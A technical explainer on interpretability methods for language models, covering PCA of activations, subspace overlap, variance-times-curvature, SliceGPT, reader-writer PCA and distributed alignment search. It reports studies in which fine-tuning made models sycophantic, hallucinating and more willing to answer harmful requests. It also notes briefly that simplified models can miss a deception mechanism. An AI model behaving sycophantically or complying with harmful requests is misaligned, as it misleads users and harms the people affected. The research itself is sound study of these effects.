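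Wang and Murfet measured how each training string affects the local learning coefficient of the two solutions. A solution has a low coefficient if its weights can vary in many ways without raising the loss. Theory predicts that training favours a solution with a lower coefficient over an equally accurate one with a higher coefficient. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised the coefficient of the nesting solution. When they added many such strings to the data, all 100 new models learned to count, and average accuracy on the held-out strings fell from 0.31 to 0.004.

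Wang and Murfet also added strings chosen to make the counting solution less favourable. Accuracy rose to 0.50, as they had hoped, but not for the reason they had predicted. The counting solution's coefficient didn't rise, and the nesting solution's coefficient fell. They suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a linear approximation.

### Side effects that ability tests miss

Researchers usually check for side effects with benchmarks of general ability, but scores on these can stay flat while other behaviour changes a lot. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that encourages either hallucination (making things up) or sycophancy, and added the matching persona vector during training. They then measured the trait, general knowledge, and how often the model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

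| Model and trait | Trait at strongest steering | Harmful requests answered, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 95% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77% | 72% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70% | 91% → 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 28% | 8% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 60% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76% | 48% → 48% |

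Without steering, the fine-tuned models expressed the traits 89–100% of the time. The hallucination vector changed refusal much more than it changed hallucination. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed.

The hallucination vector may affect refusal less strongly in other models. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have made these models comply with many more harmful requests, and Tang and colleagues suggest that steering mainly counteracted this increase. Each result also comes from a single training run.

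A single safety test would also have been misleading. In every model, results for the sycophancy vector moved in opposite directions on at least two of the three safety tests. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench rate ended where it began, while compliance with unsafe prompts from another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%.

### Measuring the overlap between subspaces

It would help to predict side effects before making an edit. An obvious guess is that removing one behaviour's subspace will affect another behaviour if their subspaces are similar. Principal angles measure this similarity. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but using only directions orthogonal to those already chosen from the same subspace.

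If the columns of $A$ and $B$ are orthonormal bases for two $k$-dimensional subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $A^\top B$. The overlap is the mean of their squares:

$$\text{overlap}(A, B) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i$$

It is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. For example, take a layer with three neurons. Let $A$ contain the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let $B$ contain (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each direction in $A$ with each direction in $B$ gives

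$$A^\top B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so the principal angles are 0° and about 53°. The overlap is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a small overlap between subspaces is far above chance. Two random two-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream have an expected overlap of 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. The Qwen2.5-14B study found reckless-or-careful subspaces for different topics, with an average overlap of 0.51.

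The overlap doesn't predict the effect of removing one of the subspaces. Suppose the network's output is the value of the third neuron, and the activation is (2, 1, 2). Removing $A$ gives (0, 0, 2), so the output stays at 2. Removing $B$ gives (0, −0.32, 0.24), so the output falls to 0.24. The overlap is the same whichever subspace comes first, so it can't explain this difference. The effect here depends on the angle between each subspace and the direction that determines the output, which is 90° for $A$ and about 37° for $B$.

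### Predicting side effects from overlap

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tested both predictors on six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their "behaviours" are categories of refusal, such as refusing requests about copyright or deception, and categories of sycophancy, such as agreeing with false claims about history or mathematics. The experiments therefore measure side effects between fairly similar behaviours.

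For each category, they took the differences between activations on matched prompts, one encouraging the behaviour and the other suppressing it, centred these differences, and kept two principal components. They then projected out one category's subspace and measured the change in the decision margin on every category. For refusal, the margin is the log-probability of the label "refuse" minus that of "comply".

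The side effects were about as large as the intended effects. In Llama-3-8B, removing a category's subspace changed the margin by an average of 4.1 for that category and 3.7 for the others. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces changed it by only 0.013, though this is again a weak control.

The table gives some results for Gemma-2-9B on harmful prompts from existing datasets, showing only the size of each change.

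| Categories A and B | Overlap | Change for B when A is removed | Change for A when B is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal goods, illegal activity in general | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Hate, non-violent crime | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Violence, cybercrime | 0.03 | 2.92 | 1.24 |
| Sexual content, disinformation | 0.02 | 3.74 | 0.58 |

In these four pairs, the largest effects occurred where there was almost no overlap. Across all pairs in the main refusal dataset, overlap was positively but weakly correlated with the size of the side effect. The correlation was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B, so overlap accounted for about 18%, 5% and 3% of the variation. Among the larger models, the correlation was 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, and Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern.

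The relationship is weak partly because the overlap and the intervention use different subspaces. Before measuring overlap, Sharma and colleagues remove the two components most correlated with the decision margin, because these could make all categories look alike. The intervention uses the original subspaces, including those components. The correlation also depends on how many components they remove. In Llama-3-8B, it was 0.54 after removing one component and 0.02 after removing four, although the side effects were identical.

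In Gemma, the size of the effect depended mostly on which subspace was removed and hardly on which category was tested. Removing the violence subspace changed the margin by 2.5 to 2.9 in all eight categories, and the smallest change was for violence itself. This may be because the intervention is a zero ablation, which shifts every prompt by the same amount. Mean ablation would show how much of the side effect comes from this shift.

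Sharma and colleagues propose the angle between a category's subspace and the decision directions as a second predictor. In the smaller models, categories with smaller angles often had larger effects on the others, and the strongest side effects mostly occurred when the overlap was also high. But in the larger models, they report several cases where larger angles went with stronger effects, so this predictor isn't reliable either.

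Using fewer dimensions made the edit more selective but weaker. In Gemma-2-9B, removing one dimension per category changed the margin by 2.1 for the intended category and 1.2 for the others. With two dimensions the changes were 4.3 and 3.8, and with three they were 4.2 and 5.1, so the third dimension added only side effects. Removing only a fraction of the subspace's contribution didn't make the edit more selective, because the intended effect and the side effects shrank together.

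## Why high variance does not imply a large effect on behaviour

The effect of ablating a component depends on both its variance and how strongly the later layers respond to its direction, and PCA doesn't measure that response. A component with a large share of the variance can therefore have little effect on the output. In the two-neuron example, ablating the component with 80% of the variance left the output unchanged.

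### Variance times curvature

Let $L(h)$ be the loss on one input as a function of the activation $h$ at some layer. Mean-ablating a unit direction $v$ changes the activation by $-zv$, where $z = v \cdot (h-\mu)$ is the score along $v$. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to each entry of $h$) and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. The second-order Taylor approximation is

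$$L(h - zv) - L(h) \approx -z\,(g \cdot v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, z^2\, v^\top H v$$

Now average over inputs. The average of $z^2$ is λ, the variance along $v$. If the first term averages to zero, and if the curvature $v^\top H v$ is unrelated to $z^2$, the average rise in loss is

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,\kappa$$

where κ is the average curvature, or how sharply the loss bends as the activation moves along $v$. A direction with variance 100 and curvature 0.001 costs 0.05 when ablated. A direction with variance 1 and curvature 0.5 costs 0.25, five times as much, and PCA would rank it far below the other because it ranks by λ alone.

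The variance and curvature along a direction $v$ can change without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose a layer feeds directly into a weight matrix. If we halve the activations along $v$ and double the weights that multiply them, the outputs stay the same, but the variance falls to a quarter and the curvature quadruples.

The first-order term is zero if the network's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token in every context, which is only roughly true of real networks. If we instead measure damage by KL divergence from the intact network's output, the term is exactly zero, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed.

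The assumption about curvature is more doubtful. A direction may matter only in certain contexts, and if its scores are also unusually large there, the formula underestimates the effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, objects to PCA on related grounds, because much of the information of interest depends on context and variance alone can't capture it. The approximation also requires small changes, so it is least reliable for the top components, whose ablation moves the activation furthest.

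Scores on different principal components are uncorrelated, so if $H$ is the same for all inputs, the effects of ablating several components add up. Discarding hundreds of components can therefore do a lot of damage even if discarding any one of them does very little. Zero ablation also removes the mean score $m$, so λ becomes $\lambda + m^2$ in the formula.

### Keeping only the top components of GPT-2

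In GPT-2, two of the residual stream's 768 dimensions account for 90% of its variance after block 3. Salfati projected the stream onto its top principal components in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity.

| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 0 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.1 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.4 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.3 |

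Losing a thousandth of the variance tripled the perplexity. Salfati concludes that importance is variance times sensitivity, the same form as the formula above, and that PCA captures only the variance.

Salfati's own measurement of sensitivity doesn't fit this explanation very well. Adding a little noise along each principal component changed the model's predictions by about the same amount for all 768 components. Salfati infers that importance is spread broadly and that no direction is safe to discard. But if sensitivity were uniform, importance would be exactly as concentrated as variance, and PCA would be an excellent guide to importance.

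Alternatively, the percentages may be misleading. Salfati doesn't say whether the analysis centred the activations or left out the first token, and a few massive activations could account for most of the total variance. If so, a thousandth of the total would be a much larger share of the variance on ordinary tokens. The damage also accumulated over six blocks, as it did when researchers replaced several modules. The experiment shows that high explained variance doesn't guarantee that a summary preserves behaviour, but it doesn't separate the effect of sensitive low-variance directions from these other causes.

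### Easy and hard features

In a cleaner test, the network's task is known exactly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to report an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). The networks learned both perfectly and reported each through a separate output, so neither feature mattered more for the task.

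The easy feature nevertheless accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but it stayed at chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four. Dropping the top components instead reduced accuracy more on the easy feature than on the hard one.

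They also steered along the difference between the average activations with and without each feature. Steering along either direction could flip the network's answer for that feature on every input without changing its answer for the other feature. The hard feature needed a much smaller push. Its direction combines low variance with high sensitivity, as the formula allows.

Part of the difference in variance arises because the networks learn the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into even lower-ranked components, so a fixed rule such as "plot the first three components" can miss it entirely.

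The bias does not always favour easy features. In residual networks trained to classify single objects in images, shape accounted for more of the variance than colour, although the networks learned colour faster. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that low-variance features are difficult.

### The angle to the predicted token

A token's unembedding vector is a direction with an obvious effect on a language model's output, because the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the rescaled final residual stream. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) uses the term "prediction direction" for the unembedding vector of the token the model currently predicts, and compares it with the main axes of variance across prompts.

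In ten instruction-tuned models, the angle averaged 83.8° to 86.7° over all layers, depending on the set of prompts. At the last layer it fell to between 73° and 82°. Guda interprets this to mean that models keep most of their variation away from the readout so that it doesn't interfere with the choice of token.

The angles alone don't support this. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction makes an angle of about 89° with a given axis and about 87° with a 12-dimensional subspace. The measured angles are, if anything, slightly smaller than expected by chance, and clearly smaller at the last layer. They still confirm that the top components are a poor place to look for the current prediction.

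A direction at right angles to the prediction direction can still have a large effect, because later layers can convert changes along it into changes in the logits. When Guda scrambled the high-variance directions that remained after removing the prediction direction, the generated text changed immediately and often switched to a different kind of task. When Guda scrambled the next group of components, the text changed later and kept its framing. The low-variance remainder was also necessary for generation.

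### Why SliceGPT can delete components cheaply

Variance is still of some use as a guide. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) shows that deleting low-variance components does less harm than deleting others. Its compression method permanently removes the lowest-variance components of the residual stream, which makes the weight matrices smaller.

It relies on the rescaling step that precedes each module. In its simplest form, RMSNorm, this step divides the activation by its length. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so for any rotation matrix $Q$ and a table of activations $X$,

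$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(XQ)\,Q^\top = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(X)$$

Multiplying $Q$ and $Q^\top$ into the weights before and after the step gives a rotated model with exactly the same outputs. Ashkboos and colleagues choose $Q$ separately for each block so that the new coordinates are the principal components of the rescaled activations, without centring. They can then delete the last coordinates by removing rows and columns from the weight matrices. The residual connection needs a small extra matrix to translate between the rotations of neighbouring blocks.

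The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, without any fine-tuning afterwards.

| Model | Original | 10% of dimensions deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.64 | 29.34 | 43.98 |
| OPT-66B | 9.33 | 9.43 | 9.85 |
| Llama-2 7B | 5.47 | 5.89 | 8.12 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.32 | 3.69 | 5.05 |

For OPT-66B, deleting 30% of the dimensions raised the loss by only about 0.05. For the Llama models, the increase was about 0.4 at both sizes. Deleting the columns with the smallest norm in the original coordinates instead raised perplexity into the thousands after just a few columns.

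SliceGPT and the GPT-2 experiment differ most in how many dimensions they discard. SliceGPT keeps at least 70% here, whereas Salfati's mildest projection kept a third. The last 30% of components have so little variance that λκ stays small unless the curvature is very large. OPT-125M is about the same size as GPT-2, and its loss rose by 0.46 when it lost 30% of its dimensions, compared with 1.1 when GPT-2 lost 67%, so the two results are not very different. SliceGPT also rescales every token's activation to the same length before PCA, which prevents a few massive activations from determining the components.

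Variance is thus a reasonable guide to which directions are safe to delete, but a much worse guide to which few directions are enough to keep. Even deletion needs care, because a model can lose specific abilities with only a small rise in perplexity. *Beyond Variance* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) halved the rank of Mistral-7B's activations by keeping the highest-variance directions. Perplexity rose only from 5.24 to 6.12, and accuracy on a grammar test fell from 84.5% to 82.3%, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 62.3% to 51.5%. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, a four-option test, so the model lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing. The losses were largest for dates and numbers, and smallest for facts about categories, such as what kind of thing something is.

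### Weighting by gradients and canonical correlation

The formula suggests choosing directions by variance and sensitivity together. Shihab and colleagues do this with the gradient $g$ of the loss. They look for a projection $P$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(g^\top (I-P)\,x\big)^2\right]$$

for centred activations $x$. The expression inside the brackets is the first-order change in loss from discarding part of the activation, and squaring stops increases and decreases from cancelling. For a single discarded direction $v$, the objective is the average of $(g \cdot v)^2 (v \cdot x)^2$. If the two factors are independent, this is the average squared slope times the variance. In a well-calibrated network, the average squared slope equals the curvature, so the objective is again variance times curvature.

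At half rank, Mistral-7B scored 57.8% on MMLU with this choice of directions, compared with 51.5% with the highest-variance directions. Its perplexity was also lower, at 5.65. In four other models, this choice gave MMLU scores about 5 to 6 percentage points higher than the variance-based choice. Both methods compress the activations to the same size, so the gain comes from the choice of directions.

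Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) uses later activations instead of gradients. Given activations $x$ at one block and $y$ at the last block, it finds directions $a$ and $b$ that maximize the correlation between the scores $a \cdot x$ and $b \cdot y$. It then finds further pairs of directions whose scores are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Correlation does not depend on scale, so a direction with very little variance can come first.

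Salfati compared the top 128 CCA directions between blocks 15 and 31 of Mistral 7B with the top 128 principal components. The overlap was only 4%, and the CCA directions predicted later activations 23% better than the principal components did. If the 4% figure uses the overlap measure from the previous section, it is close to the 3.1% expected for two random 128-dimensional subspaces of the stream, so knowing the principal components would barely help to locate the CCA directions.

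CCA has its own weaknesses as a guide to importance. It treats every direction in the last block alike, including those that barely affect the logits, and a correlation with later activations needn't reflect a causal effect. It also needs a lot of data, and Salfati's standard calibration set has 8,192 tokens, only twice the width of the stream. With so few tokens, CCA can find strong correlations in noise unless it includes a regularization penalty. Salfati applied one, but the 23% improvement would be more convincing with a much larger sample.

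### Reader-writer PCA

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looks for important directions in the weights instead of the activations. Every attention head has three matrices that read from the residual stream and one that writes to it. For a matrix $X$ with one row per stream dimension, the coupling to a unit direction $v$ is the share of the matrix's squared weights that lies along $v$:

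$$C^2(X, v) = \frac{\|X^\top v\|^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

Here $\|X\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. Adding up the couplings for all heads, plus the matrices that connect the stream to the vocabulary and to token positions, gives $v^\top S v$, with

$$S = \sum_X \frac{X X^\top}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

The top eigenvectors of $S$ are the directions that the model's heads share most. Wang calls this method reader-writer PCA, since it is PCA with $S$ in place of the covariance matrix. It leaves out the MLP neurons.

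Wang used the method to find directions needed for induction. Induction depends on token positions, so Wang chose the two of the top ten eigenvectors that were most strongly coupled to position relative to token identity. For GPT-2, the method needs only the weights. Pythia models have no matrix of position vectors, so Wang estimated one by averaging the residual stream at each position over sequences of random tokens, which requires some activations as well.

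Wang zero-ablated the two directions at the input of every layer and before the unembedding. To measure induction, Wang showed the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy and calculated how much lower the loss was on the copy. The table gives the share of this reduction that each ablation eliminated, then the rise in loss on ordinary text.

| Model | Reader-writer PCA | Top two principal components | Random plane |
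|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92%, +1.6 | 87%, +7.0 | 0.2%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 82%, +1.3 | 87%, +3.4 | 0.1%, +0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 96%, +8.1 | 42%, +3.8 | 3.0%, +0.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90%, +8.6 | 85%, +8.2 | 0.2%, +0.0 |

In the GPT-2 models, removing the weight-based directions destroyed about as much induction as removing the top principal components, but did much less damage to predictions on ordinary text. In the Pythia models, the same procedure severely damaged nearly all of the models' abilities. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8, so a model whose loss has risen by more than 8 has little ability left.

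The top principal components matter a great deal in all four models, so high variance does not imply that a direction is unimportant either. Some of the damage from removing them may come from using zero ablation instead of mean ablation, because in most of these models they lie close to coordinates with extremely large values.

### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which, unlike the methods described so far, runs the later layers on a patched activation while choosing directions. DAS starts from a hypothesis about how the network solves its task and trains a subspace to fit that hypothesis.

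Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it first computes the sum $s$ of the first two. The search goes as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$, and start with $k$ random orthonormal directions as the columns of $V$.
2. Pick two inputs, such as A = (4, 5, 1) and B = (1, 2, 3), and work out what the hypothesis predicts if $s$ comes from A and everything else from B. Here $s$ is 9 and the third number is 3, so the answer should be 12.
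3. Patch the subspace from A into B and run the later layers.
4. Compute the loss for the predicted answer, 12, and adjust $V$ by gradient descent to reduce it. Keep the columns orthonormal and leave the network's own weights unchanged.
5. Repeat with many pairs, then test the subspace on new ones.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. DAS learns a rotation so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates, rather than a few neurons as in ordinary patching, has the intended effect.

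The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which compares the patched network's outputs with those the hypothesis predicts. A score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the hypothesised algorithm (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). The original method requires the researcher to try several values of $k$. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) instead learns a mask that determines how many dimensions each variable gets.

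DAS doesn't choose directions by their variance, so it can find one that PCA would rank near the bottom. But fitting four directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream means adjusting more than 16,000 numbers, so testing the result on new pairs is essential. Even a subspace that passes these tests may work through a pathway the intact network doesn't use.

A perfect score can also have more than one explanation. The original study found perfect alignments for two tasks, judging whether things are equal and judging whether one word's meaning implies another's. In the second task, the supposed variable turned out to be separable into representations of the individual words, so the network may have stored the words themselves instead of a single judgement about them.

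### How many dimensions control an output

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used DAS to study how language models distinguish reality from other contexts. For example, a cup may be blue in reality and green in a painting, and the model has to output the right colour for each. They patched the activation at the object's token in layer 34 of Qwen2.5-3B and measured how often its answer changed to the colour in the painting.

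| Subspace patched | Switched to the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| Difference between class averages | 58.3% |
| One direction from DAS | 88.3% |
| Two directions from DAS | 96.7% |
| Four directions from DAS | 100% |

The difference between averages, a standard way to build a direction by hand, did no better than a random direction. Ordinary steering along it also had an effect within the range produced by 20 random directions. In Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, a single direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) switched the answer every time.

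The 58% baseline is surprisingly high, since a patch along one random direction should hardly change the activation. Steele and colleagues attribute this to colour information leaking through the patch and count only the margin above 58%. The comparison is also uneven, because they trained the DAS directions on the effect they were measuring but did not train the others.

Their transfer test is better evidence that the subspace is more than a flexible fit. They trained eight directions on one kind of context, such as hypothetical statements, and applied them unchanged to others, such as beliefs and past events. The directions switched the answer in roughly 80–90% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 28–38% for random subspaces of the same size.

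In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the dimensions that represent whether an answer is correct. They trained DAS subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions in five models so that swapping the subspace between a correct and an incorrect answer would flip the predicted correctness. The best size was one dimension in GPT-2 Large, three in Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, and five in GPT-2.

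Cho and colleagues point out that their other interventions couldn't have given these counts. Successful steering shows that one direction has an effect, but other directions may too. Erasing one direction can stop a linear classifier from detecting a yes-or-no property even if the network uses several directions.

The exact dimension counts from DAS are less certain than they look. A 32-dimensional subspace can contain the best five-dimensional one, so a perfect search would never do worse with more dimensions. But the scores fell by 0.01 to 0.03 from the best size to 32 dimensions, probably because the larger subspaces were harder to train or fitted noise. The best size may therefore depend partly on the amount of training data. The scores also measure how well the method separates correct from incorrect answers, not how well it controls what the model writes.

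Some hand-built directions do affect behaviour. When Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along the weights of a linear classifier for correctness, the share of wrong answers changed from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. A random direction changed it by less than one percentage point. In the language-axis study, a single principal component was enough to switch the language a model wrote in.

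The number of dimensions also depends on which output the researcher measures. In another experiment, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones go to Ben. A subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed who received the object. A second subspace, trained to change the recipient, always did so and also changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where the subspace for the reported colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

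## Whether the summary still holds on unfamiliar inputs

PCA chooses its directions from a sample of activations, and the explained variance it reports applies only to that sample. If $V$ contains the components and $C_{\text{new}}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations on other inputs, the share of variance that the same components capture there is

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(V^\top C_{\text{new}} V)}{\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{new}})}$$

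where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In the two-neuron example, the first component captured 80% of the variance. If new inputs had variance 2 along that component and 8 along the other, it would capture 20%.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified small transformers and tested whether the simplified versions still behaved like the originals on inputs unlike the training data.

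### Matching brackets

Their first task was to predict closing brackets in nested strings with 20 types of bracket. After "([]{}", for example, the only possible closing bracket is ")". The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so it is 1 at the end of this string. A model can find the bracket it has to close by looking for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth.

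The transformer had two layers with one attention head each, and it trained on 200,000 strings up to 10 levels deep. It seems to have learned an algorithm in which, roughly, the first attention layer computes the depth and the second finds the matching bracket.

An attention head computes a query $q$ for the current token and a key $k$ for each token so far, and the dot product $q \cdot k$ determines how much attention each token gets. Friedman and colleagues recorded the second layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training strings and computed their singular vectors. They then projected every key and query onto the first few singular vectors and left the rest of the model unchanged.

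With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar structures. These strings had opening and closing brackets in the same order as some training string, but with different bracket types. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Agreement also fell on strings nested more than 10 levels deep, where the original was right about 75% of the time. A different simplification, which replaced each key and query with the centre of its cluster, had the same problem.

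The strings with familiar structures had at most 30 brackets, so they were also shorter than many of the others. The researchers therefore tested short and long strings with unfamiliar structures separately. The simplified model deviated on the short ones too, so length alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

### What the leading dimensions leave out

The third singular vector separated odd depths from even ones. This is useful because an opening bracket and its partner always have an even number of symbols between them, but it doesn't identify the exact depth.

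A made-up example shows how a summary can keep this coarse fact and lose the finer one. Suppose keys and queries have two entries, the first for odd or even and the second for shallow or deep:

| Depth | Key and query | Score for a query at depth 1 | Score using the first entry only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | (−3, −1) | −8 | −9 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | (−3, 1) | −10 | −9 |

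If all four depths are equally common, the first entry explains 90% of the variance. With both entries, a bracket at depth 1 gets about seven times as much attention as one at depth 3, but with the first entry alone, both brackets get the same amount. The simplified model still works on strings that never go deeper than 2, because they have no bracket at depth 3 to take attention away from the right one.

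On short strings with unfamiliar structures, the simplified model generally attended to a bracket that was too early by an even number of positions. On the deeper strings, an eight-dimensional version did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original model often succeeded. At shallower depths, both models tended to make the same mistake, attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. The simplified model could therefore explain some of the original's errors within the familiar range, but not beyond it.

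### A simplified model that does better than the original

Simplification can also make a network look more reliable than it is. In the second layer, the original network gives nearly all its attention to one bracket, so Friedman and colleagues tried giving all of it to the highest-scoring bracket. This one-hot attention doesn't depend on any sample of activations.

The simplified model with one-hot attention matched the original closely on both familiar and unfamiliar structures, but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. On those strings, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still answered wrongly because too much attention went to other brackets. One-hot attention removed this source of error. A simplification that matches the original on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore isn't guaranteed to match it on another.

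These errors matter if researchers use a simplified model to check for dangerous behaviour. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, finding no mechanism for deception in the simplified model doesn't show that the original has none.

### From Java to other programming languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that predict the next character in computer code. The models had four layers with four heads each and were trained on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. The researchers simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

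Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which a model can often predict from nearby text. It was larger for closing brackets, and largest for words that had already appeared in the function. When the researchers reduced one head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on other languages. This head appears to be an induction head, the kind that continues repeated sequences.

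An analyst would have had some warning about this head because the summary was already poor on Java, but an average over all 16 heads would have hidden the problem.

Deeper nesting produced no clear gap in Java, unlike in the bracket task. Friedman and colleagues suggest that other features of human-written code help to predict which bracket comes next. They also trained models to translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, and found no gap when a verb appeared in new combinations. In earlier research, models that generalised well represented this verb much like the other verbs, so a summary of the training data would probably cover it. Instructions longer than those in training produced a small gap.

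### Missing cases or weak features

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps. The sample may lack the cases that make a direction vary, or the direction may vary too weakly in the sample to rank among the top components. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a feature can matter for the task and still account for little variance.

In the made-up example, if the sample contains only depths 1 and 2, the second entry is always −1, so its variance is zero and PCA can't find it. If the sample contains all four depths, the second entry explains 10% of the variance, but an analyst who keeps only one component still loses it.

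The remedy for missing cases is to add more varied inputs to the sample, and the remedy for weak features is to keep more components or choose them by their effect on the output. Friedman and colleagues varied the number of components, and in the code experiment the gap between familiar and unfamiliar code was statistically significant at every number they tried. They didn't add unfamiliar inputs to the sample or choose components by their effect, but later research on larger models has tested versions of both.

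### Changing the sample

Much of the evidence comes from model compression, where engineers replace large weight matrices with low-rank ones fitted to sample text. *FLRC* (2025) compressed Llama-3.2-3B by 10%, using samples from either WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, or C4, a collection of web pages. Perplexity on WikiText was 11.4 after fitting to WikiText and 19.0 after fitting to C4. On C4 the order reversed, with 25.8 after fitting to WikiText and 18.6 after fitting to C4. Each comparison used the same test text, so differences in text difficulty can't explain the results.

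The loss can be far greater in another language. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Compression via the Nested Activation-Aware Decomposition*, fitted low-rank matrices to English text from WikiText. For a weight matrix $A$ and recorded inputs $X$, the standard method looks for the matrix $B$ of rank $k$ that minimises

$$\|(A - B)X\|_F$$

The method can discard a direction that is absent from $X$ without affecting this error. The table gives perplexity after 30% compression.

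| Model | English (WikiText) | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, uncompressed | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, standard method | 9.5 | 688 | 813 |
| LLaMA-7B, 20% of the rank reserved | 10.1 | 250 | 205 |
| LLaMA-30B, standard method | 6.4 | 15.8 | 17.6 |

In the third row, the researchers used 80% of the rank to fit the sample and the other 20% to approximate what remained of the weight matrix, without using any text. This considerably reduced the damage in Chinese and Japanese, with little loss in English. The larger model's performance also fell much less. The pattern isn't universal, however. Compressed Mistral-7B had a perplexity of 48 on WikiText, the text the researchers had fitted it to, and only 19 on Chinese.

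Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *OjaKV*, measured the same problem in keys and values (the vectors that an attention head copies information from). Principal components fitted to WikiText missed 3.5% of the squared length of these vectors on WikiText and 25.5% on news articles. The researchers then updated the components on the beginning of the news text with Oja's rule, which adjusts them for each new vector $x$:

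$$U \leftarrow U + \eta\,(xx^\top U - UU^\top xx^\top U)$$

The first term turns the components in $U$ towards $x$, the second keeps them close to orthonormal, and η sets the step size. The update reduced the missing share to 9.7%.

Updating the components helped much less with actual tasks. On four retrieval tasks, fixed components averaged 39% accuracy. Keeping the worst-approximated tokens at full size raised this to 57%, and updating the components as well added only two or three points. On a mathematics competition, the full method scored 13%, compared with 0% for fixed components and 43% for the uncompressed model.

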